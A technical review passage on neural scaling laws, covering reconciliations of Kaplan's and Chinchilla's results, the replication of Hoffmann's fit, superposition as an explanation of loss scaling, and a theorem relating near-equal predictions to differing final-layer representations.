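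The distortion arises because embeddings make up a large share of small models and a tiny share of large ones. By Pearce and Song's approximation, a model with 10 million non-embedding parameters has about 10 million more in its embeddings. Leaving these out makes small models look smaller than they are, so the best model size seems to grow faster with compute. Pearce and Song confirmed this by training five models of 0.8 to 4.6 million parameters. The exponent relating best model size to compute was 0.49 when they counted all parameters and 0.74 when they excluded embeddings. Switching from one schedule length per model to several raised the exponent from 0.46 to 0.49, whereas Hoffmann's explanation implies it should have fallen.

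The two reconciliations differ on how much the counting explains, partly because they start from different versions of Kaplan's result. Kaplan's raw exponent was 0.88, and the commonly cited 0.73 came from a later correction for batch size, the number of tokens per update. Pearce and Song account only for the corrected figure, while Porian and colleagues account for both. Porian's breakdown of the causes is more reliable because the experiments used about a thousand times more compute and tested the warmup directly.

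The decision to exclude embeddings simplified Kaplan and colleagues' comparison of shapes, but it also helped to distort their advice on size.

### Replication and robustness

The three methods disagreed more than their similar exponents suggest. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, noticed that the third method's formula implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, whereas the other two methods implied about 20, the ratio used for Chinchilla. They also noticed that the uncertainty range reported for the third method's exponent, 0.454 to 0.455, was implausibly narrow, and estimated that such precision would have required about 600,000 training runs.

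Besiroglu et al. (2024) did not have the original data, so they reconstructed it from a figure. They read each point's model size and compute from its position and its loss from its colour. They left out five runs with very little data per parameter, whose losses were unusually high, and refitted the formula to the remaining 240.

| Constant | Original, as published | Original, before rounding | Replication |
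|---|---|---|---|
| $E$ | 1.69 | 1.6934 | 1.8172 |
| $A$ | 406.4 | 406.4 | 482.01 |
| $\alpha$ | 0.34 | 0.3392 | 0.3478 |
| $B$ | 410.7 | 410.7 | 2085.43 |
| $\beta$ | 0.28 | 0.2849 | 0.3658 |

Besiroglu and colleagues found two mistakes. Rounding $\beta$ from 0.2849 to 0.28 raises the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens. The fitting procedure also stopped too early, because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them. One of the original paper's lead authors confirmed this second mistake, which also explained the narrow uncertainty.

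The corrected fit supports the paper's main conclusion. Its exponent is 0.51, and the best model size for Gopher's compute budget is about 72 billion parameters, almost exactly Chinchilla's size, compared with 40 billion under the original fit. But the corrected constants halve the predicted difference in loss between Gopher and Chinchilla, from 0.06 to 0.03 nats.

The individual constants remain poorly determined. The standard error on $B$ is 1,293, more than half the estimate of $B$ itself. The estimate of the irreducible loss $E$ rose by 0.12 nats, which is more than the parameter term for Chinchilla. The formula can therefore predict total loss well even though it remains uncertain how much of that loss is unavoidable and how much comes from limited parameters or data.

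Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found another problem in the original paper. The published parameter counts differed by up to 15.2 per cent from the counts they calculated from the models' listed dimensions. They refitted the law with three versions of the counts, and each time the best ratio stayed near 20 tokens per parameter.

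They then deliberately distorted the parameter counts. Multiplying every count by the same factor changed the best ratio but left it constant across compute budgets. Adding a fixed number to every count made the ratio rise with compute, and subtracting a fixed number made it fall. A fixed number is a larger share of a small model's count than of a large model's, so this is the same kind of distortion that Pearce and Song traced to embeddings. The study is reassuring about errors in parameter counts, but it re-analysed Hoffmann's runs, so it cannot show that the ratio of 20 holds for other architectures or training texts.

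### Training past the compute-optimal point

A compute-optimal model has the lowest loss for its training budget, but running a model after training also takes compute, and a smaller model needs less of it. Porian and colleagues noted in 2024 that developers were increasingly training medium-sized models on more data than the compute-optimal amount.

With the replication's constants, the formula predicts that a model of 35 billion parameters would match Chinchilla's loss after about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 tokens per parameter. Training it would take 30 per cent more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. After about 2.5 trillion tokens of use, the compute saved would equal the extra compute used in training. A developer who expects heavier use than that has good reason to ignore the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter, but can still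 use the formula to estimate the loss.

However, the formula is less accurate for such models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, examined 404 runs from an existing collection and 134 of their own at Meta. They found that the formula, which is still widely used, had errors below 1 per cent in the middle of the range, but its errors reached several per cent for models with very little or very much data for their size.

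They traced the errors to the plus sign between the parameter and data terms. In a sum, the benefit of extra data is the same for every size of model. In their measurements, the benefit was larger for larger models. They therefore raised the sum to a fitted power $k$:

$$L = E + \big(A N^{-\alpha} + B D^{-\beta}\big)^{k}$$

Setting $k = 1$ gives Hoffmann's law, and any other value lets parameters and data interact, as they did in Kaplan's combined formula. Videau and colleagues tested both versions on models that were larger and had more training data than any in the fit. Fitting $k$ instead of setting it to 1 reduced the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent on three of their own runs, but only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent on seven runs from the other collection. With so few runs, the advantage at the largest scales is still uncertain.

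Even an error of 2.5 per cent matters here, because at a loss of 2 nats it amounts to 0.05 nats, about the whole difference between Gopher and Chinchilla that the original constants predict. Estimates of the best ratio of tokens to parameters are even less reliable. Videau and colleagues report that the two versions of the law give ratios that differ by a factor of 100 at the compute budgets of the largest current models. Besiroglu and colleagues had already found that their fit allowed anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at $10^{26}$ operations or more.

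In 2026, the law is still useful for planning pretraining, the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers can use it to estimate how a different model size or a longer run would change the loss, preferably after fitting the constants to their own small models. They have much less reason to treat 20 tokens per parameter as a target. Many developers then train the model further by reinforcement learning, which adjusts it to earn higher scores on tasks. The law has no term for the compute used in that stage, and it predicts the loss before that stage begins.

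### Two training runs with the same loss

The formula can also show how different two models with the same predicted loss can be. With the published constants, Chinchilla's loss is

$$1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94 \text{ nats}$$

The parameter term for a model of 280 billion parameters is only 0.052. For the total to match, the data term must be $0.083 + 0.163 - 0.052 \approx 0.195$, a little higher than Chinchilla's. Solving $410.7/D^{0.28} = 0.195$ gives about 750 billion tokens. The answer changes considerably with the constants:

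| Constants | Chinchilla's predicted loss | Tokens for a 280B model to match it | Compute, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.94 nats | 750 billion | 2.1 times |
| Original, before rounding | 1.92 nats | 690 billion | 2.0 times |
| Replication | 1.97 nats | 540 billion | 1.5 times |

All three sets of constants give a match at 280 billion parameters, and models of other sizes can match too. With the replication's constants, any model with more than about 11 billion parameters could in principle reach Chinchilla's loss, given enough fresh text. Each loss therefore corresponds to a curve of possible training runs, from small models trained for a long time to large ones trained briefly.

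If the larger model had Gopher's shape, it would have 80 layers, like Chinchilla, but its hidden states would have 16,384 coordinates instead of 8,192. It would have four times as many parameters and would have been trained on about half as much text. With the published constants, limited parameters account for about a third of Chinchilla's reducible loss and about a fifth of the larger model's.

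These differences are reasons to suspect that the two models would represent text differently, but they do not establish it. The formula's only inputs are $N$ and $D$, so the loss it predicts does not depend on whether the models' hidden states are arranged alike.

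## Superposition: deriving the loss law from geometry

The parameter term in Hoffmann and colleagues' formula describes how fast loss falls as models grow, but does not explain why. In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) propose that a wider model has more room for its feature vectors, so the vectors overlap less and cause smaller errors. From this they derive a loss that is inversely proportional to width. Their derivation is the strongest case so far for a link between loss and geometry.

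The derivation goes from geometry to loss. The reverse inference, from a loss curve alone to geometry, is much weaker because very different geometries can produce the same curve.

### The toy model

Liu and colleagues adapted the toy model that Elhage and colleagues used in 2022 to study superposition. Each input $x$ is a list of $n$ numbers, one per feature. Feature $i$ is active with probability $p_i$, and its value is a random number between 0 and 2 when it is active and 0 otherwise. The features are ordered from most to least frequent, and in most experiments an average of one feature is active per input.

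The network has to compress this list into a hidden state $h$ of width $m$, much smaller than $n$, and then reconstruct it:

$$h = W^T x, \qquad y = \text{ReLU}(Wh + b)$$

Row $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the vector for feature $i$. The hidden state $h$ is the sum of the active features' vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value. To recover the value of feature $i$, the network takes the dot product of $h$ with $W_i$ and adds a bias $b_i$. ReLU then replaces any negative result with zero, giving the output $y_i$. The loss is the squared difference between the output $y$ and the input $x$, summed over features and averaged over inputs. The model has no attention or feed-forward blocks and does not predict tokens, so it isolates the error that comes from representing many features in few dimensions.

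Liu and colleagues used weight decay to vary the amount of superposition without changing the data. Weight decay is a common training setting that shrinks the weights slightly at every step. When it is strong, the vectors of rare features shrink to zero because those features are active too seldom to counteract it. The researchers also tried negative values, which pull every vector towards a length of 1, so even rare features keep a vector.

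### Weak superposition: errors from missing features

With strong weight decay, the network represents roughly the $m$ most frequent features and ignores the rest. In the ideal case, it reconstructs the first group perfectly and outputs zero for the second. The loss is then

$$L = \frac{4}{3}\sum_{i>m} p_i$$

where 4/3 is the average squared value of an active feature. Apart from that constant, the loss is the total frequency of the ignored features. The losses that Liu and colleagues measured in this regime were close to the formula's predictions.

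How the loss falls with width therefore depends on the data. If the frequencies follow a power law, $p_i \propto 1/i^{\alpha}$ with $\alpha$ above 1, and there are far more features than dimensions, the sum is proportional to $m^{-(\alpha-1)}$. Doubling the width then multiplies the loss by 0.71 if $\alpha$ is 1.5 and by 0.5 if $\alpha$ is 2. Frequencies that fall exponentially or linearly with rank do not produce a power law.

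### Strong superposition: errors from overlap

With negative weight decay, every feature has a vector, and the errors come from interference. If only feature $j$ is active, with a value of 1, the hidden state is $W_j$. The dot product for any other feature $i$ should be 0, but it is $W_i \cdot W_j$, the overlap between the two vectors.

The typical size of an overlap depends on the width $m$. If we rotate the space so that the first of two random unit vectors in $m$ dimensions lies along the first axis, their overlap is the first coordinate of the second vector. The squares of that vector's $m$ coordinates add up to 1 and have the same average by symmetry, so the squared overlap averages $1/m$.

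Careful arrangement can hardly improve on this. For any $n$ vectors of length 1 in $m$ dimensions, with $n$ larger than $m$,

$$\text{mean squared overlap} \;\ge\; \frac{n-m}{m(n-1)}$$

Shi and colleagues give a short proof that starts by writing all the dot products in an $n \times n$ matrix. Its diagonal entries are all 1, so its eigenvalues add up to $n$, and at most $m$ of them are non-zero. The squares of the matrix's entries add up to the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is at least $n^2/m$. Subtracting $n$ for the diagonal shows that the squares of the $n(n-1)$ off-diagonal entries add up to at least $n(n-m)/m$. The largest overlap is at least the square root of the mean of these squares, so it is at least $\sqrt{(n-m)/(m(n-1))}$, which is the form of the bound that Liu and colleagues use. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, this is about $1/\sqrt{m}$.

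Small overlaps can still add up to a large error. With 50,000 features and a width of 1,000, the squared overlaps between one active feature and all the others total about 50. Ignoring the feature would give a squared error of only 1, so a purely linear readout would be much worse than no readout. Adding a bias and a ReLU removes most of this error. A bias of −0.095, three times the typical overlap, makes almost all of the interference negative, and the ReLU sets it to zero. The bias also lowers the active feature's output from 1 to 0.905, which adds a squared error of 0.009. If the overlaps are roughly normally distributed, the few that exceed the threshold add about 0.010.

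At a width of 2,000, the overlaps are smaller by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, so the bias can be smaller by the same factor, and every squared error halves:

| For 50,000 features | Width 1,000 | Width 2,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible mean squared overlap | 0.00098 | 0.00048 |
| Mean squared overlap of random vectors | 0.00100 | 0.00050 |
| Typical overlap | 0.032 | 0.022 |
| Typical angle between vectors | 88.2° | 88.7° |
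| Squared error for one active feature | 0.019 | 0.010 |

This is why the loss is proportional to $1/m$. The argument holds however feature frequencies fall with rank, as long as no small group of features dominates the errors. Liu and colleagues tested it with 10,240 features and widths from 8 to 1,024. The fitted exponents were 1.01 ± 0.05 for exponentially falling frequencies, 1.0 ± 0.1 for a power law and 0.89 ± 0.05 for a linear decline. With weak superposition, only power-law frequencies had given a power-law loss.

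### Where the 1/m rule fails

The rule fails when feature frequencies are very uneven. Only about $m^2/2$ vectors can keep all their overlaps close to $1/\sqrt{m}$. The rarer features beyond that number crowd together, and their overlaps may hardly shrink as the width grows. For power-law frequencies, the total frequency of these crowded features is proportional to $m^{-2(\alpha-1)}$. Liu and colleagues found that the exponent of the loss was close to 1 or $2(\alpha-1)$, whichever was larger, so it depends on the feature frequencies again once $\alpha$ exceeds 1.5. They present this as an observation because they have not solved the toy model mathematically.

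Superposition can also occur without the loss following the $1/m$ rule. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, trained the toy model on 10,000 features, with an average of 50 active at once. All features were equally frequent, but narrow models gave some of them long vectors and the rest vectors of almost zero length. The represented features still outnumbered the dimensions, so their vectors overlapped, but the loss fell only slowly with width. It began to fall as $1/m$ once the model was wide enough to represent every feature.

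Guo and colleagues explain the change by noting that ignoring a feature adds the same amount to the loss at any width, whereas the interference from representing it shrinks as the width grows. The critical width is roughly proportional to $E\ln(n/E)$, where $E$ is the average number of active features. In their experiment that expression is about 265. A similar calculation for a language model would require knowing how many features are active at once.

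### The test on language models

Language models are trained to minimise cross-entropy, so Liu and colleagues had to show that overlaps affect this loss in the same way as squared error. They consider a final hidden state that points exactly along the unembedding row of the correct token, $W_i$. The loss on that token is

$$L = \ln\Big(1 + \sum_{j \ne i} e^{\,W_i \cdot W_j/\lVert W_i\rVert \;-\; \lVert W_i\rVert}\Big)$$

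If the overlaps are small, each exponential is approximately the sum of a constant, a term proportional to the overlap, and a term proportional to the overlap squared. Liu and colleagues argue that the data fix the total of the constant and linear terms, whatever the width. That leaves the squared terms, which shrink as $1/m$. The argument is plausible but not a proof, since it assumes that the sum of the overlaps and the lengths of the rows do not change with width.

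They then examined four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. Treating each token as a feature, they found that every token had a non-zero row in the unembedding matrix and that the mean squared overlap between rows fell roughly as $1/m$. Token frequencies followed a power law with $\alpha$ close to 1, and for that value the toy model predicts that loss falls as $1/m$ under strong superposition.

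For the loss itself, they evaluated the models on four text collections and fitted

$$L = \frac{C}{m^{\alpha_m}} + L_0$$

The fit used the same $C$ and $\alpha_m$ throughout but a separate $L_0$ for each of the 16 combinations of family and collection. The fitted width exponent was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would therefore remove 47 per cent of the width-dependent loss, close to the 50 per cent the theory predicts.

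The overlap measurements are weaker evidence than they seem, because an untrained unembedding matrix would give the same result. Fifty thousand vectors in a few thousand dimensions have to overlap, and their mean squared overlap cannot be much below $1/m$, which is already the average for random vectors. The variation in the overlaps is more informative about training than their mean. Liu and colleagues compared this variation in the toy model and found that the trained vectors were usually more evenly spaced than random ones.

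The loss fit has a different problem, which is that wider models in these families are also deeper and have more parameters. Parameter count grows roughly as $m^{2.5}$, so any theory in which loss falls as $N^{-0.36}$ would give a width exponent of about 0.91, whatever the mechanism. The corrected fit to Hoffmann and colleagues' data has a parameter exponent of 0.35, so the new fit largely restates a known scaling law in terms of width. It also leaves $C$ as a free parameter. A stricter test would be to predict the size of the width term from the measured overlaps and row lengths.

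Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of depth and width are confounded. In slides for NeurIPS 2025, they report a fit that separates the two, as Liu and Gore's formula does, with exponents of 0.98 for width and 1.15 for depth. The width exponent is closer to 1 than before, but it is still estimated from losses alone.

In their September 2026 review, Shi and colleagues conclude that the fit supports a particular interpretation of the output head but does not establish a mechanism for the whole network. They object mainly that the theory assumes the feature vectors point evenly in all directions, that the test treats tokens as features, and that nobody measured the intermediate layers.

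These objections matter because most of a model's computation takes place before the output head. The middle layers may represent many features besides tokens, and nobody knows how many there are or how their frequencies fall with rank. We also cannot assume that directions are evenly spread there. In GPT-2's middle layers, Ethayarajh measured an average cosine of about 0.6 between hidden states, so the mean squared cosine must be at least about 0.36. For evenly spread vectors of the same width, 768, it would be about 0.0013. Hidden states are sums of feature vectors, so the feature vectors themselves may still be evenly spread, but a result for the output head cannot simply be extended to earlier layers.

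### Other explanations of the same curve

Weak superposition can produce the same curve as strong superposition if feature frequencies fall at the right rate. It would give a width exponent of 0.91 if they fell as $1/i^{1.91}$. Liu and colleagues can reject this explanation for tokens, because token frequencies fall roughly as $1/i$. With 50,000 such features, doubling the width from 1,000 to 2,000 would reduce the loss by only 18 per cent under weak superposition. But this does not rule out weak superposition among other features whose frequencies are unknown.

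A network's loss can follow a power law even if the network does not learn its features. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, Roberts and Sully, 2022) describes such a power law in a model that passes its input through fixed random weights and a nonlinear function. Training fits only a linear readout, so the hidden geometry comes from the random weights and is not learned.

The power law comes from the data. Maloney and colleagues looked at the covariance matrices of a set of images and a set of embedded Wikipedia text. In both, the eigenvalues, which measure how much the data vary in each principal direction, fell roughly as $1/i^{1+\alpha}$ over a wide range. Each direction therefore contains less variation than the last, but there is no point beyond which the rest is negligible. A model with $N$ random features can use roughly the first $N$ directions. With enough training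 data, its loss is the variation in the remaining directions, which is proportional to $N^{-\alpha}$.

The nonlinear function matters because a linear map from the input cannot create new directions. When Maloney and colleagues applied random weights and a ReLU to the images, adding features extended the power law beyond the number of input dimensions. *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* (2026) analyses more generally how random projections and nonlinear maps affect power-law spectra.

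Maloney and colleagues concluded that feature learning is probably not essential to scaling laws. They cautioned that their results might not apply in the same way to networks that learn representations, as language models do. Their model is therefore a poor guide to what language models contain, but it is a clear counterexample to the idea that a power law is evidence of a learned arrangement of features.

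Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, offer an explanation in which geometry matters but superposition plays no part. They suppose that a network maps its data onto a curved surface, or manifold, with $d$ dimensions, and approximates the correct output by dividing the surface into small regions and fitting a linear function in each. Regions of side length $s$ number about $s^{-d}$. The error within a region is proportional to $s^2$, so the loss, which depends on the squared error, is proportional to $s^4$. If the number of regions grows in proportion to the number of parameters, then

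$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

On a 12-dimensional manifold, halving the side length takes 4,096 times the parameters and divides the loss by 16.

Sharma and Kaplan tested this by measuring $d$ separately, from the distances between each hidden state and its nearest neighbours. In small networks trained to imitate random "teacher" networks with 2 to 19 inputs, $4/\alpha$ matched the measured dimension well, where $\alpha$ is now the exponent for parameters. It did not match in GPT-2, where Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53 but the measurements in the final layer were above 90. This is consistent with the theory, because the loss can fall faster than $N^{-4/d}$ if the function has a simple structure, but the bound is so loose that the GPT-2 result supports the theory only weakly.

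The mismatch is larger with an exponent that excludes irreducible loss. The theory describes how loss approaches that irreducible level, and Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.34 implies a dimension of only about 12. The measured dimension also depends heavily on which states the cloud contains. Sharma and Kaplan measured more than 90 using the last tokens of 10,000 different texts, but about 7 using 1,024 tokens from a single passage.

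Another of their experiments shows directly that networks with similar exponents can have different geometries. They built teachers by adding two or three functions, each with three inputs. The measured dimension of the students' hidden states was roughly the sum of the parts, about 6 for two functions and 9 for three. The exponent stayed close to its value for a single three-dimensional function, because a network can learn each part separately.

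Even if the exponent were exactly 1, strong superposition would not be the only possible explanation. Liu and colleagues describe an earlier family of models in which many neurons do the same job with independent errors. Averaging partly cancels these errors, as in Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues' account of the middle layers, so the loss falls as $1/m$. Extra width adds redundant copies in these models, whereas under strong superposition it adds room to represent different things. Liu and colleagues argue that the averaging explanation applies mainly to networks with more capacity than they need. This objection is reasonable, but it relies on an assumption about the network's capacity, not on the loss curve.

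### Measurements that could separate the explanations

A loss curve is not enough to distinguish these theories. Fitting it gives only an exponent, a coefficient and an irreducible loss. The theories based on missing features, random features and manifolds can each be made to match the exponent by adjusting a property of the data. Strong superposition makes a firmer prediction, but a small error in the exponent is hard to detect. Suppose the width term is 0.5 nats at a width of 1,000. At 8,000, it would be 0.075 nats with an exponent of 0.91 and 0.063 nats with an exponent of 1. The difference is smaller than the 0.02 nats that Kaplan and colleagues expected from a change of random seed.

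Other observations could separate them:

| Explanation | What sets the exponent | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Strong superposition | Overlap between packed vectors | The exponent changes with moderate changes in feature frequencies |
| Weak superposition | Frequencies of the ignored features | The model represents many more features than it has dimensions |
| Random features | Spectrum of the data | Training the hidden layers changes the exponent |
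| Data manifold | Dimension of the manifold | The measured dimension is well below $4/\alpha$ |
| Averaging | Number of redundant neurons | Neurons that do the same job make the same errors |

The most informative experiments would change one cause at a time. Shi and colleagues suggest testing whether measured interference predicts how the loss changes when the width or the feature statistics change. A researcher could train models of several widths at a fixed depth on artificial text with known feature frequencies, then repeat the runs with different frequencies. Under strong superposition, the exponent should stay nearly the same as long as the frequencies are not too uneven, whereas under weak superposition it should change with the frequencies.

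*Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) examines how loss falls during training in a toy network, and finds that without superposition the exponent depends on the statistics of the data. Fitting both the curve of loss against width and the curve of loss over training would constrain an explanation more than fitting either one alone, although neither curve measures the hidden states directly.

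The middle layers of an existing model are harder to study because researchers do not know the model's features in advance. They can estimate the features with a sparse autoencoder and measure how much the estimated directions overlap. Shi and colleagues warn that a method can reconstruct hidden states accurately without finding the directions the model uses, so the measured overlap may partly reflect the autoencoder rather than the model.

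A measurement can also track loss closely without showing what a network has learned. Sun and colleagues trained a small network to compress 1,000 features into two dimensions, using 22 training sets of different sizes. The output-sensitivity measure from their shape test had a correlation of 0.98 with the test loss. Both had fallen by the largest training set, but the network's loss was still 0.9932, slightly worse than the 0.9924 from ignoring the input and always outputting the average training example.

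Liu and colleagues suggest that language models with the same loss but different degrees of superposition may differ in reasoning or in how well they respond to reinforcement learning. They have not tested this, but the toy model provides simple examples of networks with equal loss and different superposition. Under weak superposition, the loss approaches zero as the width approaches the number of features, so a wide enough network can match the loss of a narrower one with strong superposition. The wide network reconstructs common features almost perfectly and misses rare ones entirely, while the narrow network represents all of them with some interference.

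## A theorem on near-equal predictions and unlike representations

Two models can have the same loss and still predict different tokens, so their hidden states may differ only because their predictions do. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, proved that two models can make almost the same predictions on every input even though no linear map turns one model's final hidden states into the other's. When the predictions are exactly the same, such a map exists under a mild condition.

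### Identical predictions

The proof applies to any model that computes its probabilities as

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y)\big)}{\sum_{y'}\exp\big(f(x)\cdot g(y')\big)}$$

In a language model, $x$ is the text so far and $y$ is a possible next token. The vector $f(x)$ is the final hidden state after normalisation, and $g(y)$ is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. The same formula describes many image classifiers, with class labels in place of tokens. Nielsen and colleagues call $f(x)$ the embedding, although it comes from the end of the network, not the embedding matrix. Both vectors have $M$ coordinates, and the theorem does not limit the size of the networks that compute them.

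The condition, called diversity, requires a model to use all $M$ dimensions. There must be $M+1$ inputs whose differences $f(x_i)-f(x_0)$ are linearly independent, meaning none is a weighted sum of the others. The same must hold for the differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$ of some $M+1$ labels, so there must be more labels than dimensions. GPT-2 has enough labels, with about 50,000 tokens and at most 1,600 dimensions.

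Suppose that two models with the same $M$ give identical probabilities for every input and label. Dividing one label's probability by another's cancels the denominator:

$$\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y_0\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

The left side is the same for both models, so the right side must be too. Writing this down for $M$ labels gives $M$ equations, or in matrix form

$$L^{T}f(x)=L'^{\,T}f'(x)$$

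The columns of $L$ are the first model's differences $g(y_i)-g(y_0)$, and primes mark the second model. Diversity allows a choice of labels for which $L$ has an inverse, so

$$f(x)=A\,f'(x),\qquad A=(L^{T})^{-1}L'^{\,T}$$

The matrix $A$ does not depend on $x$, so a single linear map converts all of the second model's final states into the first model's. The map is invertible because the first model's states span all $M$ dimensions. This result is called linear identifiability, and Nielsen and colleagues adapted it from several earlier papers.

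Rotating or stretching the hidden states and adjusting the unembedding matrix to compensate is a linear map of this kind. The theorem adds that there is no other way to change the final states without changing the predictions. (The unembedding rows have one further freedom: adding the same vector to all of them shifts every logit equally.)

A linear probe for one such model can be converted into a probe for the other. If a probe with weights $w$ reads a property from $f(x)$, a probe with weights $A^{T}w$ gives the same output on $f'(x)$. But $A$ can change distances, angles, nearest neighbours and effective rank. Stretching the representations far enough along one direction brings their effective rank close to 1. CKA can change too, because it ignores only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling. So two models can make identical predictions and still differ greatly on the measures that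 most papers report.

### Nearly identical predictions

Nielsen and colleagues first measured the closeness of two models' predictions by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,p')=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\,\ln\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p'(y\mid x)}$$

averaged over inputs. It is zero only when the predictions are equal. Each label counts in proportion to its probability under the first model, so disagreements about very unlikely labels hardly matter. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, that token adds only 0.000014 nats, although its log-probabilities differ by 13.8.

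For any positive $\epsilon$, however small, there are two models with an average divergence below $\epsilon$ but whose final states are not linear transformations of each other. The theorem requires at least two dimensions and at least $M+1$ labels.

A simplified version of the construction has two dimensions, four labels and four equally common inputs, one for each label. Every unembedding vector has length $\rho$.

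| Label | Unembedding, model 1 | Unembedding, model 2 | Final state of its input, model 1 | Final state of its input, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $(\rho, 0)$ | $(\rho, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ | $(1, 0)$ |
| B | $(0, \rho)$ | $(0, \rho)$ | $(0, 1)$ | $(0, 1)$ |
| C | $(-\rho, 0)$ | $(0, -\rho)$ | $(-1, 0)$ | $(0, -1)$ |
| D | $(0, -\rho)$ | $(-\rho, 0)$ | $(0, -1)$ | $(-1, 0)$ |

Model 2 swaps the positions of C and D and moves their inputs with them. No linear map can make this change. The inputs for A and B stay at $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, and a linear map that fixes those two vectors fixes every other vector too, but the input for C has to move from $(-1, 0)$ to $(0, -1)$.

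Each input's state still points straight at its own label, so both models give the correct label the same probability. They disagree only about wrong labels. For A's input, model 1 has logits of $\rho$ for A, 0 for B and D, and $-\rho$ for C, while model 2 has 0 for C and $-\rho$ for D. The divergence is the same for all four inputs:

$$\text{KL}=\frac{\rho\,(1-e^{-\rho})}{e^{\rho}+2+e^{-\rho}}$$

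For large $\rho$ this is about $\rho e^{-\rho}$. As the vectors get longer, the gap between the log-probabilities of C and D grows only in proportion to $\rho$, while the probabilities shrink exponentially.

| Length $\rho$ | Probability of the correct label | Loss (nats) | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.907 | 0.097 | 0.13 |
| 6 | 0.995 | 0.0050 | 0.015 |
| 9 | 0.9998 | 0.00025 | 0.0011 |
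| 12 | 0.99999 | 0.000012 | 0.00007 |

The two models' final states do not depend on $\rho$, so they differ by the same amount in every row. Canonical correlation analysis measures how similar they are. It finds the pair of directions, one in each model's cloud of states, along which the states correlate most strongly, then finds further pairs uncorrelated with the earlier ones. The mean of these correlations is 1 if an invertible linear map relates the clouds. Here it is 0.5 at every length, because the states correlate perfectly along one diagonal and not at all along the other.

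Nielsen and colleagues simulated a pair of models with a stronger rearrangement. As the length rose from 3 to 18, the divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 nats, while the mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001.

### From near-equal predictions to equal loss

A corollary extends the result to loss. If every input in a dataset has only one correct label, two models can have the same loss, as close to zero as desired, without any linear map between their final states. The two models in the table are an example.

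So there are three degrees of agreement between models, with different consequences for the last layer:

| What the two models share | Consequence for their final states |
|---|---|
| The same average loss | No guarantee, and their predictions may differ widely |
| Nearly equal predictions, by KL divergence | No guarantee of a linear relation |
| Exactly equal predictions | An invertible linear map relates them, given diversity and equal width |

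A scaling law forecasts only the average loss, and models with the same average loss can make very different predictions. Suppose that a text continues with "heads" or "tails" equally often. One model gives them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8. Both have an average loss of 0.92 nats, but the KL divergence between their predictions is 0.83 nats.

Two models with a small divergence between them usually have similar losses, but not always. The text may contain tokens to which both models assign almost zero probability, and those probabilities can differ by a large factor without adding much to the divergence.

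To find out whether two language models make nearly the same predictions, researchers therefore have to compare the predictions themselves. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (2025) does this by averaging KL divergence over contexts. It also explains why a common alternative, correlating two models' losses token by token, can mislead. The correlation would be near 1 for two models that predict tokens from their frequencies alone, even if one were much more confident than the other, and near 0 for two untrained models, even though both spread probability almost evenly over the vocabulary.

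*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) compares versions of Pythia-410m that differ only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the order of the training data. Two of the nine new training runs had loss spikes, and their final predictions differed from those of the other runs much more than the other runs' predictions differed from each other. A loss forecast based on the number of parameters and training tokens would have been the same for all nine.

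### How far the theorem applies to language

Natural text violates the corollary's assumption of one correct label per input. The loss on any data is the entropy of the correct labels, averaged over inputs, plus the KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. The entropy is zero when each input has one correct label, but for text it is the irreducible loss. In a finite training set, most long contexts occur only once, so the corollary could apply to a model that had memorised the set. But scaling laws are mainly useful for forecasting loss on unseen text, where the loss cannot approach zero.

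Ambiguity restricts how a model can arrange its labels. If we add a fifth input to the four-label example, followed by B or C with equal probability, Model 1 can represent it with a state that points halfway between B and C. Its loss on the input then approaches the minimum of 0.69 nats as $\rho$ grows. Model 2 can't do this because its vectors for B and C point in opposite directions, so any state that raises one logit lowers the other by the same amount. Its loss on the input is lowest when the state is zero, which gives all four labels a probability of one quarter and a loss of 1.39 nats. A single ambiguous input therefore rules out this swap for any model with near-minimal loss.

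Real text has many ambiguous contexts, which may rule out many rearrangements, but not necessarily all of them. Nielsen and colleagues point out that often only a few next tokens are plausible, so most of the vocabulary has negligible probability and barely affects the divergence. In language, near-equal predictions probably still allow some difference in representations, but neither the theorem nor the corollary gives an estimate of how much.

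The results also cover only the last layer. Nielsen and colleagues describe what identical predictions imply about earlier layers as an open problem, which would have to be solved before a corresponding theorem could be proved for those layers. Even when predictions are exactly equal, the linear map therefore doesn't cover the middle layers, where interpretability researchers do much of their work. The two models must also have final states of the same width. A model of Gopher's shape is twice as wide as Chinchilla, so the theorem doesn't apply to that pair even if their predictions are identical.

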